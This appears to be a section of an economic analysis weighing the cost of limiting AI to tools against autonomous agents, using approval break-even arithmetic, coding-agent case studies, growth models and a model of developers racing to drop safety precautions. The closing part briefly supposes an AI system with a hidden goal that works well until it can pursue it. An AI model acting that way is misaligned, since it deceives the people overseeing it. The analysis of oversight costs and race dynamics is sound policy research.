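The 18 extra hours are worth paying for if they prevent expensive enough mistakes. If approval costs *c* per job, and in a share *q* of jobs it catches an error that would otherwise get through, it breaks even when the average error costs

*E* = *c*/*q*

At $100 an hour, 18 hours cost $1,800. If approval catches an error in 5% of jobs, it pays for itself when those errors cost more than $1,800/0.05 = $36,000 each. If it catches an error in only 1% of jobs, those errors have to cost more than $180,000 each. Both thresholds would be higher if they included the cost of finishing later.

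Few mistakes in a slide presentation cost $36,000, but deleting a customer database easily could. It therefore makes sense to require human approval only for some steps. If nearly all the expensive errors are in payments and deletions, and approving only those takes one hour instead of 18, the break-even point falls from $36,000 to $2,000.

The same arithmetic is much less helpful for disasters, because nobody can estimate their probability well enough to tell one in a million jobs from one in a billion. Suppose a job could contribute to a loss of control costing $10 billion. At one in a million, the average cost is $10,000 per job, over five times the price of approving everything. At one in a billion, the average cost is $10, and approval isn't worth it on these grounds.

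### Whether the person catches the errors

The formula also assumes the approver improves the result. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of the AI systems in them were far weaker than today's.

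*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who used only their usual references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who could consult GPT-4 often didn't take its advice, even though it was better at diagnosing the cases, so giving them the final say reduced accuracy as well as adding time. However, the researchers wrote GPT-4's prompts with care, and someone had already picked out the relevant facts and written them down, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

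If an approver catches five errors in every 100 jobs but wrongly overrules the AI in six, approval adds one error per 100 jobs and also takes the approver's time. This is a good reason not to require approval for routine judgments that an AI makes better than people do. It is a weaker reason to drop approval as a safety measure, because an approver who is worse than the AI at diagnosis can still notice that the AI is about to email patient records to a stranger.

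In software, human reviewers still reject many of the changes that AI agents propose. In May 2025, Microsoft began an experiment in which GitHub's Copilot coding agent proposed changes to the code of .NET, a widely used programming platform, and people decided whether to accept them. Over ten months, the agent submitted 878 proposals and the team accepted 535, according to a summary on daily.dev. Success rates ranged from 84.7% for cleaning up old code to 54.5% for making programs faster. Reviewing code replaced writing it as the slowest part of the work.

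Suppose a review takes an hour and costs $100, and one proposal in ten contains a real mistake that the automatic tests miss. Review then pays for itself if such a mistake costs more than $1,000, and mistakes in software that many companies depend on can easily cost more than that. The success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team gave the agent proper setup instructions, so better instructions could meet part of the apparent need for approval. Some of the tests the agent wrote may have treated mistaken behavior as correct, which made them an unreliable check on its own work.

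### Freelance projects finished by agents

The evidence for autonomous work has improved quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly for clients on Upwork, in fields including architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. The average project took a freelancer 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

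An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work without help. Trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. They judge the work as a whole because a design can meet every item on a checklist and still look unprofessional. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time.

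The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In the same table, its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%, so a single new model roughly doubled the score.

An agent that fails on 59% of projects still needs someone to check its work, but only at the end. Suppose checking a finished project takes one hour, and a freelancer redoes every failed project from scratch. If all projects take the average time, the expected human labor per project is

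1 + 0.587 × 28.9 ≈ 18 hours

This is 38% less than the 28.9 hours a freelancer would need alone. With the 2025 agent, the same method would have taken 29.2 hours, so checking its work would have taken slightly more time than it saved. Having a person review only finished projects therefore sacrifices very little of what the agent can do, and the client doesn't pay for the failures.

Approving each step would take much longer. If an agent takes 300 steps on a project and each approval takes two minutes, the approvals take ten hours. Even if the agent succeeded every time, the approvals would use up over a third of the time it was meant to save, and nearly all of it on the median project.

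These calculations are the closest the index comes to measuring the cost of approval, because it compares agents with unaided people and includes no freelancers using the same model as a tool. Such freelancers might do well, since a model that cannot finish an animation may still write the script and produce half the images, and the index gives no credit for partial work like this. Mazeika and colleagues note that earlier research found AI close to human level on specific tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web research, which suggests that AI could help workers a great deal.

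The index also leaves out physical work, projects that require talking to people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. A score of 41.3% therefore doesn't mean that agents can do 41.3% of remote work.

### Large software rewrites

GitHub rewrote its Copilot runtime, the program that runs its agents' sessions and connects them to tools, in the language Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Agents wrote most of the new version's more than 800,000 lines. Programmers used to advise strongly against rewriting a large program in another language, because it could occupy a team for years while customers saw no improvement.

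Stephen Toub, who led the rewrite of the GitHub Copilot runtime in Rust, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that such a large rewrite was not affordable before agents. It would have taken a whole team "a year or two", he writes in a passage quoted in *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026). It actually took three weeks of Toub's time and about $120,000 in model costs, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

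Toub's teammates reviewed the code and wrote the parts that connect it to other programming languages (Jovanović, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026), although no human read all 800,000 lines. The team accepted the work in 128 proposals, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). That is an average of over 6,000 lines per proposal.

At 400 lines an hour, an invented but plausible speed, reading every line would have taken 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work. That would have cost more than the models did, but much less than employing a whole team for a year or two. So GitHub could have had a person approve every line and still saved a lot of labor, though the project would have taken longer unless several people shared the reading.

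The rewrite of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, went much faster and depended less on human review. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, ported 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. At the peak, 64 copies of the model worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that using the model would have cost $165,000 at public prices, and that the work would otherwise have taken three engineers a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

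The agents saved their work in 6,502 sets of changes. At five minutes each, a person would have needed 542 hours, or more than 13 working weeks, to approve them all. In the busiest hour, the agents saved 695 sets, which would have taken one person 58 hours to approve.

Sumner replaced this kind of approval with two automatic checks. Two other copies of Claude reviewed every line. They saw only the change, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The new program then had to pass all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running before he accepted the result.

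He also supervised the process for most of the 11 days. Two minutes after he set the agents to work on all the files, some began running commands that interfered with the others' unsaved changes, so he had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands. If he worked ten hours a day, he spent 110 hours, just under 2% of the roughly 6,000 hours that three engineers work in a year. This estimate matches the lower share in the example at the start of this section, but it leaves out the work he and his colleagues did after the 11 days.

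The rewrite introduced 19 known faults into features that had worked before, all of which the team has fixed. In one case, the old code had a necessary instruction inside a safety check. Rust removes checks of that type from the version users receive, so the instruction disappeared. The old and new lines looked almost identical, so a tired human approver could easily have missed the problem as well. The first release in Rust also fixed 128 faults from the last release in the old language.

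Rewrites suit agents especially well because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex notes that agents tend to miss hidden behavior in the old system, and that new software is harder because nobody can fully specify in advance how it should work or feel. An agent building a new product would probably need people to make more decisions, which would reduce the advantage of autonomy.

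Toub and Sumner both compare their projects with what engineers would have done without AI. To measure the value of autonomy, a company would have to give another team the same model but only let the model propose code, with engineers running every command themselves. That team would also finish well ahead of engineers without AI, so the savings in both cases come from assistance as well as autonomy.

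### Customer support and science with AI assistance

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,179 customer support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. With the assistant, they resolved 14% more issues an hour. New and less skilled workers improved by 34%, while the most experienced barely improved. The study compared workers with and without the assistant, so it doesn't show how the AI would have performed without human approval.

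A 14% increase means each issue took about 12% less time. A chatbot that resolved one in eight issues by itself would save the same amount of staff time, if all issues took equally long. This is a modest target for current systems, so keeping a person in every conversation probably gives up most of the possible savings in customer support. However, the assistant in the study was much weaker than today's models, and a better one would save more time even with a person sending every reply.

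The figures for scientists are self-reported. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, a speed-up of about 1.2 times in a 40-hour week. They put most of the saved time back into research, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial time spent verifying AI output.

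Autonomy is worth less when the backlog of untested ideas is growing. If a laboratory can test two ideas a month and already has 20 waiting, an AI that proposes more without approval only makes the queue longer. Faster experiments would help, but their speed depends on equipment, materials and living cells. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes AI as less helpful in the laboratory. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu says that discovery is still limited by tasks that AI may not yet do well.

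Autonomy matters more for research done on a computer. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist quoted by Google DeepMind, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing the analyses their agents ran overnight. If each analysis needed approval before the next could begin, the agents would stop soon after everyone went home. Latysheva also says agents are not yet fully reliable, which is why someone still has to review their work.

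*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after only about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a task called for more expertise than others of its type. The messages don't show how often they checked answers in other ways, such as running the code or reading the cited paper. Still, the pattern fits the break-even formula, because people put more effort into checking where they expect more errors.

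### Mathematics, where an answer can be enough

Some of the most valuable recent work by AI needed almost no action in the world. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model worked as an oracle would, with a person writing the question and the model returning a paper.

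The restriction has little downside here because the answer is the product. A proof is valuable as soon as someone has it, while a factory plan is worth much less until someone builds the factory. A false proof also does little harm if nobody relies on it. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. Withdrawing a manuscript is far easier than recovering a wrong payment.

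People also don't have to check every proof themselves. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. If a mathematician needs 40 hours to check each of the roughly 400 remaining papers, the total is about 16,000 hours, or eight years of one person's work. But the model doesn't have to wait for these checks, and experts can begin with the results they care about most.

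Limiting a mathematical AI's actions would reduce its output only if the limits prevented it from running a proof checker in an isolated workspace.

Few other fields have such good automatic checks. An answering system can also give a legal opinion or a marketing plan as its answer, but a person has to read it and judge whether it is right. The system can still save most of the work of writing a legal opinion, but not the time the client spends deciding whether to follow it.

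### How much work people delegate

When people are free to choose, they both hand tasks over to AI and work on tasks with it. Anthropic's Economic Index calls the first kind of use automation and the second augmentation, which also includes learning something or asking for feedback. In the September 2025 edition, automation made up 77% of business uses of Claude through the API, which connects Claude directly to a company's own software, and about 50% of uses on the Claude.ai website.

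Collaboration on the website then became slightly more common. In November 2025, Anthropic classified 52% of conversations there as augmentation and 45% as automation. Augmentation had reached 53% by February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Automation also fell sharply in the API data over the same period, though PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows were classified.

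These figures suggest that people don't delegate everything as soon as they can. They had better models in February 2026 than a few months earlier, and still chose to stay involved in about half of their conversations. But the index counts conversations, not hours of work or their value. A question about a recipe counts as much as a task that takes an agent all night, so a small share of conversations could account for most of the labor.

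Anthropic's index also counts work as automation when a person still decides whether to act on the result, as when someone asks Claude to translate a letter and then sends the translation. A tool AI could do this job equally well. Even the 77% figure for businesses therefore includes an unknown amount of work that a restriction on action would hardly affect.

### Which kinds of work lose the most

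The table shows the estimated losses for different kinds of work if an AI could only give answers and proposals, and people had to carry out every action. No trial has measured these losses directly, so the ratings are judgments based on how often the work requires an action, how quickly someone has to take it, and whether a computer can check the result.

| Kind of work | What people would have to do | Loss without autonomy |
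|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | Ask the question and read the result | Very small, if the model can use a proof checker |
| Forecasts, research summaries and advice | Decide whether to act on the answer | Small |
| Laboratory science | Choose and run the experiments | Small while experiments are the slowest part, larger if robots run them |
| New software and design projects | Run each step and make the choices that the brief leaves open | Moderate to large |
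| Customer support | Send every reply | Large for routine questions, small for difficult ones |
| Rewriting or repairing large programs | Run thousands of commands and tests | Very large |
| Driving, or stopping a cyberattack in progress | Approve actions within seconds or less | Nearly all of the value |

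## What a whole economy would give up

Adding up the losses in individual jobs does not give the loss for a whole economy. If automated researchers are not allowed to work this year, the economy also goes without their inventions in every later year. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, estimated the total by comparing two imagined economies from 2025 to 2045: Tool World, where AI only assists people, and Agent World, where it can replace them. Sytsma chose these as opposite extremes and does not predict either.

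### How the two economies work

Both economies start with the same output, population and technology. Output in Tool World is

*Y* = *K*ᵅ(*AL*)¹⁻ᵅ

where *Y* is GDP, *K* is the stock of ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of human workers. The exponent α, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, measures how much output depends on capital. Doubling the workforce without adding any machines would raise output by 57%, because 2⁰·⁶⁵ ≈ 1.57.

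In Agent World, AI workers join the human ones:

*Y* = *K*ᵅ[*A*(*L* + ω*N*)]¹⁻ᵅ

*N* is the number of AI workers and ω is the number of people whose work each one can do. Companies get more AI workers by buying computing hardware, so *N* = χ*C*, where *C* is the stock of hardware and χ is the number of AI workers that one unit can run. Hardware gets 15% cheaper every year. After a "takeoff" year, AI workers can also help create more of themselves. Sytsma represents this by letting χ rise as hardware gets cheaper, at a rate set by an exponent η. By 2045 hardware costs 96% less than in 2025, so one unit runs 26 times as many AI workers if η is 1, but only 1.4 times as many if η is 0.1.

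Technology improves through research. As Sytsma describes it, the growth rate of *A* is

λ*R*/*A*ᵠ

where *R* is the research effort and λ makes the model match recent productivity growth of 0.9% a year. The exponent φ, set at 0.45, makes new ideas harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Each time technology doubles, the same research effort produces 27% less growth.

If *H* is the number of human researchers and *M* the number of AI researchers, the research effort is

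- **Tool World:** *R* = (1 + ψ_tool)*H*
- **Agent World:** *R* = *H* + ψ_agent*M*

Sytsma lets ψ_tool vary between 0.1 and 0.9, so AI assistance can at most nearly double a human researcher's output. In Agent World, an AI researcher produces as much as ψ_agent human researchers, and only the hardware limits the number of AI researchers.

The numbers for Agent World are mostly guesses, as Sytsma makes clear:

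| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People replaced by one AI worker (ω) | 1 to 10 | An AI can work day and night, and perhaps faster |
| Human researchers matched by one AI researcher (ψ_agent) | 1 to 20 | The same, and research needs less physical work |
| AI workers per unit of hardware (χ) | 0.00001 to 0.01 | Estimates of the human brain's computing power |
| Share of GDP spent on AI hardware | 0.3% to 10% | From recent cloud spending to a wartime level of effort |
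| Takeoff year | 2026 to 2030 | Forecasts by people in the AI field |
| Strength of self-replication (η) | 0.1 to 1 | No data |

The hardware requirement, χ, affects the results most, but its range is oddly high. Sytsma starts from an estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. One day of computing at that rate is a petaflop-day, so a person's average working day takes about a quarter of one. Even the most efficient AI worker in the range needs 100 petaflop-days, about 400 times as much. If AI workers were as efficient as brains, there would be far more of them than in any of the simulations.

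### The 1,000 simulations

Sytsma ran both economies 1,000 times with different values from these ranges.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean output in 2045, compared with no AI | 1 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 was 3.55 times Tool World's, but a few explosive runs lift that average above the typical ratio. If both economies grew steadily for 20 years, the ratio would be (1.058/1.020)²⁰ ≈ 2.1 at their mean growth rates and about 1.65 at their median rates. Nine runs with a ratio of 1.65 and one with a ratio of 20.6, for example, would also average 3.55. Sytsma reports that some runs ended with Agent World several orders of magnitude ahead, but at most three of the 1,000 runs can have reached a ratio of 1,000, because all the ratios add up to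 about 3,550.

Tool World finished ahead in 2% of runs, by about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. This happened when AI workers were inefficient and hardware was scarce. Judging from the equations, another reason seems to be that human researchers in Agent World get no help from AI tools. A real economy that allowed agents could also use tools, so it shouldn't do worse unless the agents caused harm.

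Several figures are inconsistent within the report. The 2045 ratio appears as three, 3.6 and "nearly four". Hardware loses 10% of its value a year in the main text but 15% in the table of parameters, and the upper limit for ψ_agent is either 10 or 20. The printed equation for technology also multiplies the research effort by *A*ᵠ instead of dividing by it, so a higher φ would speed up discovery, although according to the text it slows discovery down. These errors don't change the general result, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

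A larger discrepancy affects one of the report's policy conclusions. For runs where AI made up at least 90% of researchers, the report gives Agent World's growth advantage by 2045 as over 15, over 25 or over 30 percentage points a year in different passages. The advantage was small when AI made up less than a quarter of researchers. Sytsma concludes that partial adoption might capture only a fraction of the benefits.

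The simulations don't really test this, because nobody in them chooses the AI share of researchers. The share is high in runs where AI workers happen to be cheap and plentiful, and the economy in those runs would grow quickly anyway. The runs also differ more than the percentages make it seem. A 50% share means one AI researcher per human researcher, while 90% means nine and 99% means 99.

### How much safety would have to be worth

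Sytsma also calculated how valuable Tool World's other benefits, such as safety, would have to be to make up for its lower output. The calculation discounts future output by 8% a year, so output in 2045 gets only about a fifth of its full weight. The discounting strongly affects the result because the two economies differ most at the end.

A decision-maker who hardly minds risk would need Tool World's output to be 23% higher over the 20 years, a gain equal to 2.8 times 2025 GDP, to consider it as good as a world with AI agents. A very cautious one would need only 10% more, or 1.2 times GDP (the report also gives 1.3), which is about $32 trillion for the United States. The cautious decision-maker needs less because they give most weight to the runs that turn out badly, where agents add little. If the growth advantage continued after 2045, the range would rise to 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

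These amounts are small compared with the loss from a catastrophe that killed everyone. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), which studies this trade-off, values a life at $10 million, a typical American estimate. Spread over roughly 340 million Americans, $32 trillion is about $94,000 each, or just under 1% of that value. By the same arithmetic, 2.8 times GDP is about 2%. Counting only losses through 2045, Tool World would therefore be the better choice if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than one or two percentage points. Counting later growth raises that threshold to between two and six points.

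This calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would lower the threshold. It also applies the $10 million figure beyond its normal range, since economists usually infer such values from much smaller risks to individuals.

Jones's own model has a simple rule. Suppose that each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a share *g* permanently, but has a probability δ of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

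δ × *v* < *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States *v* is about 6. If *g* is 10% and δ is 1%, the cost is 0.06 and the benefit is 0.10, so people should use the AI. If δ is 2%, the cost is 0.12 and they should stop at once.

As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, and at some point they should stop even if δ is only 1%. When they reach that point depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal:

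| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Jones made up the 1% and 2% risks to show how the model works. 10% growth is also much more than agents add in most of Sytsma's runs. With Sytsma's average gain of 3.8 percentage points, the first year of using agents would be worthwhile only if it carried an extinction risk below 0.6%.

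If AI also cut death rates in half, the acceptable risk would rise from 4% to 25% or more, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an account of Jones's work from Stanford's SIEPR. But the higher figure reflects the value of having advanced AI at all. A comparison of agents with tools should count only the additional lives that agents would save, and tools may be able to find many of the same treatments.

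### What a year's delay costs

Sytsma estimates that reaching takeoff a year earlier would be worth about 60% of GDP (20% to 380% in the middle 90% of runs), or 5% for each month. Sytsma infers that safety measures would cost too much if they delayed takeoff by more than about 24 months, since that delay would cancel out the 1.2 times GDP that a very cautious person would need from Tool World's safety.

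The estimate is probably too high, because the formula adds up every increase in output from takeoff to 2045, including growth that would have happened anyway. With a takeoff in 2028, steady growth of 4.6% gives 60% of GDP. But ordinary growth of 2%, without a takeoff, gives 21%. Subtracting this leaves about 40%, which changes the 24 months to roughly three years.

The cost of delay also depends on how developers use the time. Sytsma assumes that they have already made the agents safe. If making the agents safe takes a year's work, starting a year earlier without that work would not lead to Agent World as the model describes it.

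### What Tool World leaves out

Agent World is deliberately optimistic, because Sytsma intended it as an upper limit on what agents could add. In it, nobody spends time unemployed, power shortages don't delay data centers, and agents need no monitoring. But the comparison also depends on Tool World, which is very pessimistic, with AI raising output by only 3% after 20 years.

One reason is that Tool World's AI helps only researchers, who make up about 0.5% of the workforce. The equations leave out tools like the assistant that made customer support workers 14% faster in the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. If tools made all workers 14% more productive, output would rise by about 9% (1.14⁰·⁶⁵ ≈ 1.09), three times the total gain from AI in Tool World.

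Tool World also has no AI workers, not even narrow ones such as self-driving trucks. If narrow systems did a fifth of all work and the people they replaced found equally productive jobs, the effective workforce would grow by a quarter and output by about 16%. Past productivity growth already includes the effects of ordinary automation, so Tool World implicitly includes automation at its old pace, but no speedup from narrow AI.

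The limit on research tools may matter most. After OpenAI's hundreds of mathematics results, it is hard to see why a system that only answers questions could never do more than 90% of one researcher's work for each person using it. If answering systems instead multiplied research output by ten, then under Sytsma's equation technology would be about three times as advanced by 2045 as it would be without them, and economic output would be at least twice as high. That is close to the gap between the two economies at their mean growth rates, even though no AI in this example has to act on its own.

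A tenfold increase is much less plausible in biology, where someone has to run the experiments. But running experiments would also slow down AI researchers in Agent World, unless they had robots to do it.

### The jobs that remain

Sytsma's other major assumption is that AI workers are perfect substitutes for people, so adding more of them always raises output. With 99 AI workers for every person, each as productive as a human, output would be 20 times higher even without new buildings or machines.

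Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, make nearly the opposite assumption. In their model, every task is essential, so the slowest tasks hold back everything else, which they call "weak links". A restaurant with an instant, free cook still can't serve more customers than its waiters can handle. If AI does some tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

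(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where *s* is the share of all costs that those tasks account for. The number σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, but the results change enormously with other values:

| Tasks that AI does in unlimited amounts | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
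| All cognitive labor (a third of GDP) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything except 5% of the economy | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Free and unlimited cognitive labor yields a gain of only 19%, partly because the formula leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, labor there would double and the gain would be about 48%. Many office workers could not become electricians or nurses quickly, so the true figure might be between the two.

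Jones and Tonetti also simulate automation over time. If AI continues the historical pattern across American business, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

Jones and Tonetti ran both versions with about 3% of tasks permanently reserved for people. This scenario is more informative about partial restrictions than either of Sytsma's extremes. In the slower version, the restriction makes no visible difference for 75 years, because people would still be doing many other tasks without it. In the faster one, it prevents the explosion in income within a few decades. Growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at the reserved tasks, which they set at 0.5% a year.

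A safety rule would probably be more expensive than this, because in the simulations people keep the tasks that machines do worst. Regulators would reserve for people the tasks that are most dangerous to automate, such as running power grids or training new AI models, and AI might be very good at those. The cost would then start as soon as AI could have done those tasks.

History also suggests that a complete freeze on automation would greatly slow productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between then and 2023, even with existing machines still improving. With a lower σ of 0.1, the loss is 57%. The exact figures are uncertain because they had ChatGPT estimate which tasks had been automated. None of the proposals for limited AI would go as far as a complete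 freeze, since they would still allow ordinary machines and many narrow systems.

### Why forecasts differ so much

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about growth to how seriously people take these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a response to Jones, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because automation will come sooner than Jones considers.

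Models with fewer bottlenecks tend to produce explosive growth. One is *GATE* (2025), which the research group Epoch AI built to study how investment in AI leads to automation. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI concedes that no single model can include every bottleneck, but warns that adding more of them to reduce the predicted growth can amount to choosing the answer in advance. That is a fair criticism of models with a low σ, but it applies equally to Sytsma's assumption of perfect substitution, which removes the bottleneck.

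At the low end, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices of data and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares Acemoglu's projection with scenarios by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, in which growth reaches 18% a year. In the extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030.

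These estimates cover everything AI might add, so they set an upper limit on what the economy could lose from a restriction. If Acemoglu is right, AI of all kinds would add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, so giving up autonomous AI for that time would lose less than 1%. However, Acemoglu published the estimate in 2024, before agents could do much of the work they do now.

Few models cover AI that is between a tool and an agent. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the United States and China in five stages, from AI as a collaborative tool to AI as an independent producer. Jones and Tonetti's model is more useful for estimating the economic cost of a restriction, because people in it can keep particular tasks while AI does the rest.

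### Slow organizations

Even if agents can do a job, companies may take years to let them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organizations than by what AI can do. If AI finds promising drugs faster, for example, each drug still needs years of clinical trials. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and they want researchers to look for ways to speed up the trials.

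They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. Sytsma assumes that every AI researcher is at least as good as a human one. AI already exceeds that standard in parts of mathematics but apparently doesn't meet it in open-ended research, so a single number for all research is misleading.

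Past technologies give reason to expect slow change. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a period that includes the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarizes a recent article by Jones, points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth did not speed up. But people still had to operate those computers and decide what to do with the results, a bottleneck that an agent able to do both would remove.

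A temporary restriction on agents would cost much less if companies were slow to adopt them. If companies needed ten years to reorganize around agents, and Agent World's extra growth began only in 2035, its output in 2045 would be about 1.4 times Tool World's at the mean growth rates, instead of 2.1 times. A ban on agents that ended in 2035 would then have cost almost nothing, provided that companies could prepare for agents during the ban. If they could start reorganizing only after it ended, the ban would delay the gains by ten years.

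The risks might arrive before organizations adapt. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make the dangers arrive sooner, because damaging a single link can cause great harm. An AI that is superhuman only at programming would add little to GDP in his model, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system. Restricting such a capability early could prevent a lot of harm at a low cost to the economy.

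Some organizations would lose more than others, though. A hospital that needs ten years to change its procedures might hardly notice a restriction on agents, while a new software company that had planned to rely on them from its first day would immediately lose most of its advantage.

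## How competition pushes developers to drop restrictions

A company that would lose most of its advantage without agents has little reason to give them up unless its competitors do too. Similarly, AI developers might all prefer a market where everyone sells restricted systems, but each can gain by being the first to lift the restrictions.

### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's precautions.

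A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

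*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this formula gives more than 1. Each extra team lowers *s*, because a team that will probably lose anyway has less to protect by being careful.

If teams know one another's capabilities and enmity is 1, the leader can only be as safe as its lead is large. With a lead of 0.3 it chooses *s* = 0.3, because a more careful leader could lose to a second team that took almost no precautions. For µ = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

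| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but adding teams can reduce risk when each team knows only its own capability and when skill matters much more than cutting corners. With µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

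The least intuitive result is that information about capabilities can do harm, and this has become more relevant. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams effectively didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies now publish benchmark scores with each new model, and competitors can try the model the same day. Keeping progress secret might reduce the pressure to drop restrictions, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

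The model fits today's market imperfectly. It has a single winner, whereas several companies now sell similar systems, and any of them could cause harm. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that systems need some safety to be effective in the real world. An agent that deleted its customers' files would indeed be hard to sell, but a system with a hidden goal could work very well until it had a chance to pursue that goal.

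### Two companies choosing between a tool and an agent

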